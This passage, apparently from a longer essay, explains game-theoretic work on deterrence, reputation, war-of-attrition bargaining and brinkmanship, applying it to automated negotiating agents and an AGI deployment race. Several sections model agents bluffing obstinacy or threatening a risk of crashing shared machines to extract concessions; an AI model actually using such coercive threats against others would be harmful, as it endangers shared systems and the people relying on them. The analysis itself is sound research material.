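B may face many challengers, and how it treats one of them may affect the rest. Selten described a puzzle about such cases in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town a competitor decides whether to enter the market. In the last town, the store has no later entrants to deter, so it tolerates the competitor. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, which implies that the store should never start a price war. This is puzzling because fighting the early entrants seems like a good way to deter the others.

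In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this result changes if competitors think there is even a slight chance that the store is a type that fights every entrant, similar to the obstinate type in bargaining. An ordinary store then has reason to fight early on, because tolerating one entrant would reveal that it is ordinary.

Even a small chance that B is resolved can deter many challengers. Suppose B meets a series of challengers, each of whom knows what happened before, and suppose an unresolved B's payoff from a fight is 0 instead of −10. In the last encounter, the challenger holds back only if it believes the chance that B is resolved is above 1/6. With two encounters left, a chance above 1/36 is enough, because an unresolved B would sometimes fight to protect its reputation. With three left, the threshold is 1/216. A 1% chance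 that B is resolved therefore deters every challenger until only two encounters remain.

An unresolved B has less reason to fight for its reputation if fighting leaves it with a payoff of −10. It then ends up 12 units worse off than if it had yielded, and gains 3 units for each later challenge the fight prevents, so the fight must prevent more than four challenges for B to benefit overall. Later challengers also have to hear about the fight and regard their own case as similar. Many copies of one program might share a reputation, since a fight by one copy is evidence about the others. That evidence loses much of its value if their owner then updates the program.

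### When the rival can strike first

A defender's resolve does not deter a rival that is likely enough to disable it before it can respond. Suppose A can try to disable B's means of fighting before demanding 8. With probability s the attempt works and B has to yield. Otherwise B fights and A gets −10. A's expected payoff is 8s − 10(1 − s) = 18s − 10, which is more than 5 when s is above 5/6. Greater resolve would not change this payoff, because B already fights whenever it can. This is why Ellsberg preferred missiles on submarines.

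A fight that is worse for A still helps to deter A, but only because A can avoid it by leaving B alone. If a fight gave A −100, the attempt would need a probability of success above 0.97 to be worthwhile.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which holding back offers no such protection. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. Here preemption means deploying first, not disabling the rival. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

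leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same for both players, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. For example, if V is 6, I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 10, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5, so each player would rather lead even though leading means an expected loss. If D rises to 100, the payoffs become −48 and −50, and leading is still better by 2.

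In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a player that waits survives, and π is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's weapons. A first strike is worthwhile only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same numbers, this threshold rises from 12 when D is 10 to 102 when D is 100, so the fear of disaster does restrain the players here.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If both players could hold off, neither would face the catastrophe, and its size would affect their choices again. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from catastrophe outweighs the advantage of moving first. By Tan's reasoning, a threat of shared ruin gives A little reason to comply if A expects the same ruin either way, even if a program would carry out the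 threat automatically.

### The record of states' threats

States have made enough threats for researchers to count how often they work. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats between states already at war, implicit demands, and demands that a rival accept the loss of something already seized. He included apparent bluffs because it is often clear only in hindsight that a threat was insincere. The threats rarely carried an explicit deadline, although Schelling thought that such threats needed one.

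Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used these cases to examine whether nuclear weapons help a state make others comply. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book, reports that threats from nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. When only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%. The nuclear states had 10 successes, which implies about 50 threats, so six more successes would have closed the gap. With so few cases, the figures are better evidence that nuclear weapons give no large advantage than that they are a handicap. Their earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), likewise found nuclear states no more likely to succeed, even after allowing for possible selection effects.

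*Standoffs*, a chapter of the book, gives three reasons to doubt a nuclear threat meant to change the existing situation. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory because they may destroy what is in dispute. Using them would bring sanctions and isolation. And a state making such a threat rarely has its survival at stake, so it has less reason to accept those consequences than a state defending itself. Britain's nuclear weapons did not help it make Egypt reopen the Suez Canal peacefully in 1956, and China's did not help it make Vietnam end its invasion of Cambodia in 1979.

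The main objection is that success rates don't measure bargaining power, because powerful states may demand more. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30%. If each group succeeds half the time, their success rates are equal, yet the strong states win far more. Fey and colleagues' model raises the same concern, because a state that expects its rival to have high fighting costs makes a larger demand and accepts a greater risk of refusal.

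Kyle Beardsley raised a different problem in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book. Ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which may distort comparisons with other states. He also questioned how the authors decided which state was the challenger, using the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable view of nuclear weapons in the same 2013 journal issue as Sechser and Fuhrmann, finding that states with nuclear superiority tended to prevail in crises. In a post on Duck of Minerva, he wrote that the result held both among all states and among nuclear states alone. Kroenig used a different set of cases, the International Crisis Behavior data. *Standoffs* objects that about 85% of the crises in it contain no coercive threat, and that studies of such data often count military victories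 as successful coercion. One example is the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States and its allies won after their threat failed to make Iraq leave Kuwait.

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that both camps neglect how states choose which crises to enter. A state that expects to lose can give way early, so the states that remain in a crisis are well matched, and their weapons don't predict who will prevail. A surprise threat gives the target no chance to withdraw beforehand, so a large nuclear advantage should help the threatener. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time and reported that the successes generally fitted this account.

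*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* catalogues American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970, using more than 124,000 archival documents. Its results cast doubt on theories about costly signals, such as tying hands and sinking costs, and about reputation. Those theories may still describe real incentives, but they are an uncertain guide to whether a particular threat will work.

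### Successes that leave no trace

Evidence about deterrence is harder to interpret. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 58 crises in which one state threatened to defend another from attack, and they judged the threat successful in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted the same definition of deterrence but thought that only 10 of the cases met it and that at most two of those were successes. Lebow and Stein (1990) stressed how hard it is to know whether a supposed attacker ever meant to attack.

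Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that the disagreement was about more than how to classify cases. States decide whether to start a crisis partly by judging whether the defender will fight. If the defender already looks likely to fight, only strongly motivated challengers start one, and they are the hardest to stop. Lebow and Stein discarded cases in which the threats were not very credible, which left them with the cases in which threats are most likely to fail.

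The deterrence game shows how this happens. Suppose there are two kinds of challenger, a vulnerable one that gets −10 from a fight and a hardy one that gets 2. The vulnerable challenger holds back when p is above 1/6, and the hardy one only when p is above 1/2. If p starts at 0.1, both demand 8. B then makes a threat that raises p to 0.4, and the vulnerable challenger withdraws. Now suppose B has a stronger reputation and p starts at 0.3. Only the hardy challenger makes a demand, and a threat that raises p to 0.4 doesn't stop it. With the stronger reputation, B faces fewer challenges, but the threats it does make fail.

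When a threat deters a challenger from making a demand, no crisis occurs, so a record of crises can't be used to distinguish that challenger from one that never wanted more. A log of offers between automated agents has the same gap, because it includes the demands A made but not those it considered and dropped. Simulated crises can fill part of the gap, since an experimenter can vary B's threat and compare how often A makes a demand.

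## Bargaining with a rival that may be unable to back down

A chain store can deter entrants by fighting as though it were a type that always fights. Similarly, a negotiating agent can gain by holding to its demand as though it could not accept less. If its rival does the same, neither side knows whether the other will ever give in.

The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul built the standard model of this problem in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). In their model, each side has a small probability, z, of being an obstinate type. An obstinate type makes one demand, accepts any offer that meets it and always rejects anything less. An ordinary type wants the highest payoff it can get and may concede at any time. Each agent knows its own type, and both know the two probabilities.

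Suppose A and B each demand 6 of the 10 units, a share of 0.6, so an agent that concedes gets 0.4. The disagreement outcome is again 0 for each. Each has a discount rate of 0.1 per hour, so a payoff loses about a tenth of its value for each hour of delay.

### Why ordinary agents imitate obstinate ones

Suppose A proposes an even split, which an obstinate A would never do. B now knows that A is ordinary, but A still doesn't know whether B is obstinate. A's only reason to hold out is that B might give in first, and A can't wait forever for a rival that may never move. If A plans to give in at noon, B won't give in at 11:55. A then gains nothing by waiting those last five minutes, so it should give in at 11:55 instead. The same argument applies to each earlier moment, so A gives in almost at once.

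The economist Roger Myerson worked out this argument in 1991 for bargaining where only one side might be obstinate, and Abreu and Gul extended it to bargaining where both might be. An ordinary agent that offers a compromise gets no more than it would by conceding, so it imitates the obstinate type until it is ready to concede completely. The result is a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to quit loses.

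In Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, which has no obstinate types, the details of the procedure affect the outcome even when offers are very frequent. If A needs two milliseconds to make a counter-offer and B needs one, A gets a third of the pie. Abreu and Gul proved that such details stop mattering in their model once both sides can make offers often enough. Faster messages don't shorten the dispute either, because its length depends on how much each agent loses from an hour's delay.

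### How fast each side concedes

An ordinary A can take 0.4 now or wait for B to concede, which would give A 0.6. At a discount rate of 0.1 per hour, A loses 0.04 per hour by postponing the 0.4. If B concedes at a rate of 0.2 per hour, waiting brings A an expected gain of 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04 per hour, which exactly offsets the loss.

B has to concede at this rate in equilibrium. If it conceded more slowly, A would give in immediately, and if it conceded faster, A would not give in at all. Let αA and αB be the two demands and rA and rB the discount rates. The concession rates are then

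λA = rB(1 − αA)/(αA + αB − 1)

λB = rA(1 − αB)/(αA + αB − 1).

The denominator of each fraction is the amount by which the two demands exceed the pie. B's rate depends on A's discount rate because B has to concede just often enough to make waiting worthwhile for A. In the example, both rates are 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2.

### Who concedes at the start

Only ordinary agents concede, so each hour without a concession makes it more likely that the agents still holding out are obstinate. If A does not concede at the start, the probability that it is obstinate is zA multiplied by e^(λA·t) after t hours. It reaches 1 at

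TA = −ln(zA)/λA.

By then any ordinary A would have conceded. At a concession rate of 0.2 per hour, that point comes after 11.5 hours if z is 0.1 and after 23 hours if z is 0.01.

In equilibrium, the probabilities that A and B are obstinate must reach 1 at the same moment. Suppose A's reached 1 first. An ordinary B would then concede at once, since it could not win. But an ordinary A that foresaw this would hold out rather than concede just beforehand, so B could not be certain that A was obstinate.

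The agent with the longer time therefore has to make up the difference by conceding at once with some probability. Suppose zA is 0.1 and zB is 0.01. For the probability that B is obstinate to reach 1 after 11.5 hours, it has to start at 0.1 rather than 0.01. If B concedes at once with probability F, the probability that B is obstinate, given that it is still holding out, rises to 0.01/(1 − F). This equals 0.1 when F is 0.9, so B concedes at once 90% of the time.

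An ordinary A then expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. An ordinary B expects 0.40, the share it gets by conceding at once. Most disputes end immediately, so the two agents together lose only about 0.02 of the pie to delay.

If each agent has a probability z = 0.1 of being obstinate, neither has to concede at the start. Each ordinary agent expects 0.40 of the pie, and about a fifth of the pie is lost to delay. Half of these disputes end within 1.7 hours. Only the 1% in which both agents are obstinate never end, so almost all of the loss comes from late agreements.

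| Chance that A is obstinate | Chance that B is obstinate | Immediate concession | Ordinary A expects | Ordinary B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | B, with probability 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | B, with probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.01 | A, with certainty | 0.40 | 0.60 |

When the concession rates are equal, who concedes at the start depends only on the ratio of the two agents' probabilities of being obstinate. If both probabilities start at 0.01, raising A's to 0.02 gains A one unit of capacity, even though B is still 98% sure that A could back down. B can cancel that gain by raising its own probability to 0.02.

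Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, treats the time T as a measure of an agent's weakness. Impatience weakens an agent indirectly. If A's discount rate doubles to 0.2 while z is 0.1 for both, B has to concede twice as fast to keep A waiting. B's probability of being obstinate then reaches 1 in half the time, so A has to concede at the start with probability 0.68.

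An obstinate agent does slightly worse than an ordinary one that imitates it. When z is 0.1 for both agents, an obstinate A expects about 0.39 instead of 0.40, because it gets nothing when B is also obstinate. A therefore gains from B's belief that A may be obstinate, but not from being obstinate.

### Choosing what to demand

Abreu and Gul's full model has several obstinate types with different demands, and an ordinary agent chooses which one to imitate. With a higher demand, the agent gets more if the rival concedes, but its reputation for obstinacy grows more slowly. The rival would get only a small share by conceding, so it loses less by waiting. The ordinary agent is then less likely to concede in any given hour, so an hour without a concession is weaker evidence of obstinacy.

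Suppose z is 0.01 for both and B demands 0.7 while A demands 0.6. B's concession rate is now 0.1 and A's is 0.133. B would need 46 hours to establish that it was obstinate, compared with 35 for A, so B has to concede at once with probability 0.68. B's expected payoff is 0.40, the same as if it had demanded 0.6, but A's rises from 0.40 to about 0.51.

B loses more from its greedy demand as obstinate types become rarer. If z is one in a million for each agent, B concedes at once with probability 0.97. Abreu and Gul showed that delay disappears if both probabilities shrink towards zero at the same rate and there is an obstinate type close to every possible demand. The two agents then share the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the more patient agent gets two thirds, while equally patient agents split the pie evenly. Levin notes that these limiting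 shares correspond to the Nash bargaining solution.

That result depends on the agents having closely spaced demands to choose from. If the only obstinate type on either side demands 0.6 and the agents are otherwise identical, delay wastes a fifth of the pie however small z is. If both can imitate a type that demands 0.51, each expects 0.49 and delay wastes only 2%.

Delay can also persist when only one side knows its own costs, as Pei and Vairo (2023) showed in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*. In their model, a buyer does not know whether a seller's production cost is low or high. If the buyer offers a price between the two, a high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so it can hold out for the whole surplus. A low-cost seller would like to pass for a high-cost one, and only a costly delay discourages it. The buyer still gains from such an offer if the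 two costs are far enough apart and low-cost sellers are common enough.

The B with spare capacity resembles the high-cost seller. It refuses 2 units because a breakdown is worth 3 to it, and A could mistake this for obstinacy. But this B would accept an offer of 4 units, which a B committed to 6 would refuse.

### Obstinate types in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's game as a series of laboratory experiments. Players made demands in the first stage and decided when to concede in the second. The experimenters introduced obstinate types to give ordinary players a reason to imitate them, and subjects did so, as the theory predicts. They also found signs that some players did the opposite, opening with demands that gave way to the obstinate types.

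Subjects departed from the theory mainly by making more aggressive demands and staying in conflict longer. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, consider this consistent with a meaningful amount of obstinacy among the subjects. That would make the real z, the probability that a player is obstinate, higher than the experimenters had set it. Raising z from 0.1 to 0.3 on each side would increase the share of pairs that never agree from 1% to 9%.

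Aggressive demands could explain some of the long conflicts without any extra obstinacy. If A and B both demand 0.8 instead of 0.6, their concession rates fall from 0.2 to 0.033. The median dispute then lasts more than 10 hours instead of 1.7, and each ordinary agent's expected payoff is only 0.20. So the theory may describe the subjects' waiting more accurately than their demands.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite field data from eBay's Best Offer platform, where Backus and colleagues found in 2020 that only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Many ended without agreement, some after a considerable delay. This pattern fits the model when z is not negligible, but it could also arise because buyers and sellers don't know each other's valuations. The laboratory experiments are better evidence for imitation because the experimenters controlled which obstinate types were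 in the game.

### One reputation in several negotiations

Once a firm that bargains with two unions has conceded to one of them, it can't easily claim that it never gives in. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser modelled this problem with a central player who conducts two negotiations at once. In their model, everyone sees every concession, and the central player is either obstinate in both negotiations or ordinary in both.

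Suppose A is bargaining with B over 10 units and with a third agent, C, over another 10. Each agent demands a 0.6 share and has a discount rate of 0.1. The probability of being obstinate is 0.1 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.4 for C. If neither B nor C could observe the other negotiation, an A that is not obstinate would expect 5.8 units from B and 4 from C, or 9.8 in total. If B and C can both observe both negotiations, it expects 9.2 in total.

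C is the most likely of the three to be obstinate, so it can wait at first while A and B try to outlast each other. If A concedes to either rival, it reveals that it is ordinary and has to concede to the other as well. Waiting therefore postpones a payoff of 8 units for A instead of 4, so A loses twice as much per hour. B has to concede at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2 to make the wait worthwhile for A. The probability that B is obstinate then rises twice as fast and needs a smaller jump at the start, so B concedes at once with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. A gets 10 units in total if B concedes at once and expects 8 otherwise, which averages 9.2.

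A larger dispute with C makes A's position worse. Suppose A and C are dividing 30 units while A and B are still dividing 10. A now has to concede to both at once with probability 0.37. It expects 16 units in total, instead of 17.8 from separate talks. B expects 4.7 units instead of 4, although it is the least likely of the three to be obstinate. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that, for the same reason, creditors who hold out against a government may get generous terms when the government has more at stake with other creditors. They do not test this application of the model.

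Sharing a reputation makes no difference if A is at least as likely to be obstinate as each of its rivals. If A is the least likely to be obstinate, its total stays the same, but the stronger rival loses and the weaker one gains. A loses when its probability of being obstinate lies between those of its rivals. This loss can occur even when obstinacy is rare. In the example with two equal disputes, A would still lose 0.6 units if all three probabilities were a thousand times smaller.

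Concealing who conceded doesn't solve the problem. In one extension, the outside party sees only that the central player has reached an agreement elsewhere. Because obstinate players never concede, any agreement makes the outside party think the central player is less likely to be obstinate. The central player can then lose even if it began with the strongest reputation of the three. To get the benefits of separate talks, A would have to conceal the agreement itself.

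### What could make an automated agent seem obstinate

Abreu and Gul take z as given, and none of the studies above measured it for automated agents. The following points are therefore inferences from the models.

A fixed instruction is the most obvious source of obstinacy. Suppose one operator in ten gives its program a minimum that nobody can change during talks, and rivals can't tell these programs from the rest. Every program, including those free to concede, then starts with a z of 0.1. Each operator would do slightly better with a flexible program that imitates the rigid ones. But if many operators chose flexible programs for this reason, rigid programs would become rarer and z would fall.

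Inspection could remove this uncertainty. If B reads A's code and finds a rule for conceding, A's z falls to 0. If B's z is 0.01, A's expected share then drops from 0.58 to 0.40. A could refuse to show its code, but B might take the refusal as evidence that A can concede.

Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, found a similar effect in a model where one player can threaten to take the dispute to a third party, such as a court. Obstinate players can justify their demands and issue an ultimatum whenever they get the opportunity, while ordinary players may bluff. Silence hurts a player if the rival expects obstinate players to issue ultimatums more often than ordinary ones, and helps if the rival expects the opposite. When opportunities come fast enough, the harm outweighs the benefit, and the player with the option has to settle immediately on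 the rival's terms. By analogy, a program that could easily prove it was bound might lose more by staying silent than one that couldn't prove it.

An agent built on a language model may be firm without being obstinate in Abreu and Gul's sense. They discuss a type that makes a fixed demand but would accept anything above 80% of it. If A demanded 6 units but would take slightly more than 4.8, B would do better to offer that amount than to concede all 6. The result that a compromise amounts to a concession then no longer holds, and the details of the bargaining procedure can matter again. An operator who relies on a language model's firmness would therefore need to know how it responds to offers just below its demand, as well as how often it repeats that demand.

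The operator's behaviour also affects z. If A's operator can change the instruction within an hour, B has to judge whether the operator would let capacity stand idle for longer than that. B might therefore expect a concession even if it considers the program perfectly rigid.

Many identical copies of a program could build a reputation quickly. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 1% chance that the program is obstinate, and that an ordinary copy would hold firm in half of its disputes. After seeing five copies hold firm, the rival should put the chance at 24%, and after ten, at 91%. These figures are too high if ordinary copies hold firm more often when rivals are watching. The calculation also assumes that all the copies have the same instructions.

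The same link between copies would make their reputation fragile, because a single concession could show every rival that the program can concede. The copies would then resemble the central player in Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, and one strong rival could weaken their bargaining position against all the others. An operator could give the copies different instructions so that one copy's concession revealed less about the rest, but its refusals would then also be weaker evidence about them.

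## Threatening a risk of disaster instead of a certain one

If some rivals can never concede, an agent that threatens certain disaster will sometimes cause one. It can make this less likely by threatening only a chance of disaster. *Randomization of Promises and Threats* (Schelling, 1980) describes someone who wants to threaten with tear gas but has only a grenade. By committing to a percentage chance that the grenade will go off, they in effect turn it into a smaller weapon.

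When a promise succeeds, the promiser has to keep it, so promising more than necessary is wasteful. Threatening more than necessary doesn't have this drawback when the threat succeeds, because the threatener doesn't carry it out. The main reason to scale a threat down is that it can fail.

### How an agent can threaten what it would never choose

Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other has no reason to believe this. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if neither of them wants it to, so the other has a reason to row. The first person only has to start a process that may end in disaster, without ever choosing the disaster itself. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance."

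Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of a risk of disaster. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff, where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. On the slope, a person may slip despite trying not to, and drag down anyone on the same rope. The slope is also uneven, so nobody knows exactly how much risk the next step adds.

The chance of disaster has to come from something the threatener doesn't fully control. If A says it might crash a shared system but can still choose whether to do so, B can predict that A won't. In a nuclear crisis, the chance could come from a false alarm, a mechanical failure or panic. Schelling added that even a government with cool-headed leaders doesn't fully control its decisions, which may depend on who is in the room or on someone acting with delegated authority.

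He used this idea to explain how Western troops in Europe could deter a Soviet attack even if they were likely to lose, since any fighting would have raised the chance of a nuclear war that neither side wanted. This deterrence didn't require the United States to choose nuclear war to defend Paris, which the French doubted it would do.

### The usable range of risk

Suppose B has demanded 8 of the 10 units. A can give way at once and get 2, or it can demand 8 itself and threaten to overload the machines that both agents use. If B yields, A gets 8 and B gets 2. If B defies A, the machines crash with probability r, and each agent gets −10. If the machines don't crash, A gives way, so A gets 2 and B gets 8.

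B expects 8(1 − r) − 10r = 8 − 18r from defying A and gets 2 by yielding. An ordinary B therefore yields once r reaches 1/3.

Now suppose half of all rivals can never yield, perhaps because their operators have forbidden it, and A can't tell which ones they are. If r is at least 1/3, A gets 8 from the rivals that yield. Against the others it expects 2(1 − r) − 10r = 2 − 12r. Its overall expectation is

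0.5 × 8 + 0.5(2 − 12r) = 5 − 6r,

which is more than the 2 it gets by giving way only if r is below 1/2.

| Risk if B defies A | Ordinary B | A expects | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Defies | −0.4 | 20% |
| 1/3 | Yields | 3 | 17% |
| 0.4 | Yields | 2.6 | 20% |
| 0.5 | Yields | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | Yields | −1 | 50% |

A does best with the smallest risk in the range, which is just large enough to make an ordinary B yield. Below that point, every B defies A, so a risk of 0.2 causes more disasters than a risk of 1/3.

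The range depends on the share of rivals that can yield, y. The threat benefits A only when r is below y/(2(1 − y)). When y is 0.4, the upper and lower limits are both 1/3, so no level of risk is worth threatening. A threat of certain disaster benefits A only if more than two thirds of rivals can yield, and even then A would do better with a risk of 1/3.

A larger risk can be better than the smallest effective one if rivals differ in how badly a crash would hurt them. Suppose a crash would leave half of them with −10 and another 30% with −4, and the remaining 20% can never yield. A risk of 1/3 makes only the first group yield, while a risk of 1/2 makes the second group yield too. A's expected payoff rises from 3 to 5.6 with the larger risk, and the chance of disaster falls from 17% to 10% because more rivals yield.

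All these figures assume that A will go through with the overloading. Once B has defied it, A gets 2 by giving way but expects −2 from running a 1/3 risk of a crash. A penalty of just over 4 for backing out would bind A, compared with more than 12 if the crash were certain. The smaller threat is therefore easier to make credible, but A still needs either a way to bind itself or a risk that arises without A making a further decision.

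### Starting the process before the rival answers

A could instead begin overloading the machines and stop when B complies. Compellence often has to work like this. Schelling imagined a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands and complies, so the driver can't make the threat without risking a crash. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat.

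Whether such a threat is worth making can depend on how long the rival needs to comply. Suppose overloading carries a 2% risk of a crash per minute, and B needs five minutes to move its work and comply. The total risk over that time is 9.6%, so A expects 6.3 instead of 8 from a rival that complies. B runs the same risk while complying, which makes compliance less attractive. An ordinary B now complies only if defying A would mean a total risk of about 40%. If half of all rivals can never yield, A expects less than 1.8 from the threat and does better to give way at once. If B could comply within a minute, A would expect about 2.7.

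Schelling's ideal device was a box that nobody could switch off, containing a roulette wheel that might set off a war on any day until the rival complied. He suggested that a more automatic device may be less risky, because the rival has less reason to prolong the danger to test the threatener's nerve. That advantage depends on the rival being able to comply, because if it cannot, the device will eventually cause a disaster.

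### A contest of resolve

So far only A has created risk, and A has fixed the amount in advance. The political scientist Robert Powell modelled crises in which the risk keeps rising until one side backs down or disaster strikes. His *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run to prevail. An agent that gets 8 by prevailing, 2 by yielding and −10 from a crash has a resolve of (8 − 2)/(8 + 10) = 1/3. Resolve resembles Ellsberg's critical risk, but the risk comes from a loss of control instead of the rival's choice to punish.

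The contest resembles an auction in which each side's bid is the highest risk it will accept before quitting. The side with the higher bid wins, but both sides face the risk set by the lower bid, because the risk stops rising when the first one quits. This is similar to the war of attrition in Abreu and Gul's model, except that waiting hurts both sides through danger instead of delay.

In this contest, A doesn't have to bind itself. Compared with yielding, A gains 6 if B quits and loses 12 if the machines crash. Near the start, letting the risk rise by one percentage point lowers A's expected payoff by about 0.12, so the added risk is worth taking if there is more than a 2% chance that B will quit in the meantime. A can reach a dangerous level of risk through small steps that each seemed worth taking.

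If both sides know which of them is more resolute, no crisis occurs. Suppose A's resolve is 1/3 and B's is 1/2, with B ending at −4 after a crash. A knows that B would outlast it, so it would gain nothing by running a risk. A gives way at the start and takes 2 units.

Private information makes disaster possible because each side may think it is probably the more resolute. Suppose the agents differ only in how much a crash would harm them, and each thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, an agent with a resolve of 1/3 quits when the risk reaches 9%, and one with a resolve of 1/2 quits at 26%. About 19% of these contests end in a crash, averaged over all possible pairs of agents.

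The agents in this example quit well below their resolve because running more risk improves their chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In one of Powell's own examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

Powell also varied how resolute one state believed its rival to be. The risk of disaster was low when the state was confident that its rival was weak, rose as it became less clear which of them was more resolute, and fell again once the rival seemed likely to be. A reputation for resolve helps a state because its rivals back down sooner, which also lets the state press somewhat harder.

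*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988), however, presents an earlier model in which the more resolute state may lose, and greater resolve can even reduce a state's chance of prevailing. Reducing misperception in that model may also make a crisis less stable. The later model suggests one way this could happen. If A was wrongly confident that B was weak, better information might leave A unsure which of them was more resolute, and the danger would rise.

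Protection against disaster can also increase the danger. Powell argued that a missile defence would make the United States more willing to press its interests in a crisis and, unless it was extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the country. Backups could have a similar effect on A. If they improved its payoff after a crash from −10 to −4, its resolve would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. If B behaved as in the example above, A would then hold out until the risk reached 26% instead of 9%.

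Powell argued that leaders in brinkmanship theory can be very reluctant to raise the risk of disaster and still more reluctant to back down. He was replying to critics who took the theory to mean that leaders run risks eagerly. He cited the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without either side deciding to start it, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to influence Soviet choices. This supports the theory's account of how leaders think, but one crisis can't show how often such risks end in disaster.

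The standard model leaves out military strength. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) added a trade-off between power and risk, and found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. According to a Rising Powers Initiative summary, a sharper trade-off makes very violent conflict less likely but milder clashes more likely. In the capacity dispute, a system that is easier to crash might similarly discourage heavy overloading but make minor interference more common.

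### Attitudes to risk when bargaining continues

In Powell's contest, the dispute ends when one side gives in. If the same agents will bargain again, giving in does further harm because it reveals weakness. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models this situation over infinitely many rounds. In each round, a proposer makes an offer and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. Rejection is the disaster, leaving both with nothing for that round, as a strike might. Brinkmanship here means opening with an offer that only a weak vetoer would accept.

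Suppose A makes the offers, and B needs at least 2 units to accept in a single round if it is weak, or 5 if it is strong. If B accepts a low opening offer, A learns that B is weak and offers only 2 in every later round. If B rejects it, A concludes that B is strong and, if it can, offers 5 in every later round. A weak B therefore has a reason to reject the low offer, and A has to compensate it for revealing that it is weak.

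The compensation required is often too large for brinkmanship to work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A can offer 5 units. If B values each round half as much as the one before, A has to open with at least 3.5 units. If B values each round two thirds as much, A has to open with at least 5. A strong B would accept that too, so the offer would no longer separate the types, and brinkmanship becomes impossible. This is why Hwang finds that brinkmanship is unlikely to succeed. It is already hard to compel a rival that has to trust that no second demand will follow, and it is harder here because B knows that a worse offer will follow.

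The proposer's attitude to risk determines whether it gambles on a low offer. Hwang finds one kind of equilibrium in which a sufficiently risk-seeking proposer makes a low offer, and another in which a sufficiently risk-averse proposer offers enough for every type to accept, if it has enough to give. The two kinds never exist under the same conditions. In Hwang's numerical example, even a risk-neutral proposer makes an offer that every type accepts.

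A vetoer can sometimes protect itself by refusing in advance to hear any offer below a set minimum. Hwang's example is a union whose leader has no authority to discuss a wage below $10 an hour. This can help if the employer can probably pay that much.

The model fits repeated contract talks better than nuclear crises because a disaster in it means losing only one round, and the vetoer chooses it. In Schelling's account, neither side chooses the disaster. Hwang's real examples, including North Korea's isolation and American government shutdowns, illustrate the result but do not test it.

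The same concern about the future can also eliminate the usable range of risk. Suppose B expects other agents to take 3 more units from it in later deals if they see it yield. An ordinary B then yields to A only when r reaches 1/2. If half of all rivals can never yield, A gains nothing by threatening that level of risk.

### How the risk can get out of hand

None of these studies measured the risks for automated agents, so the problems below are inferences from the models.

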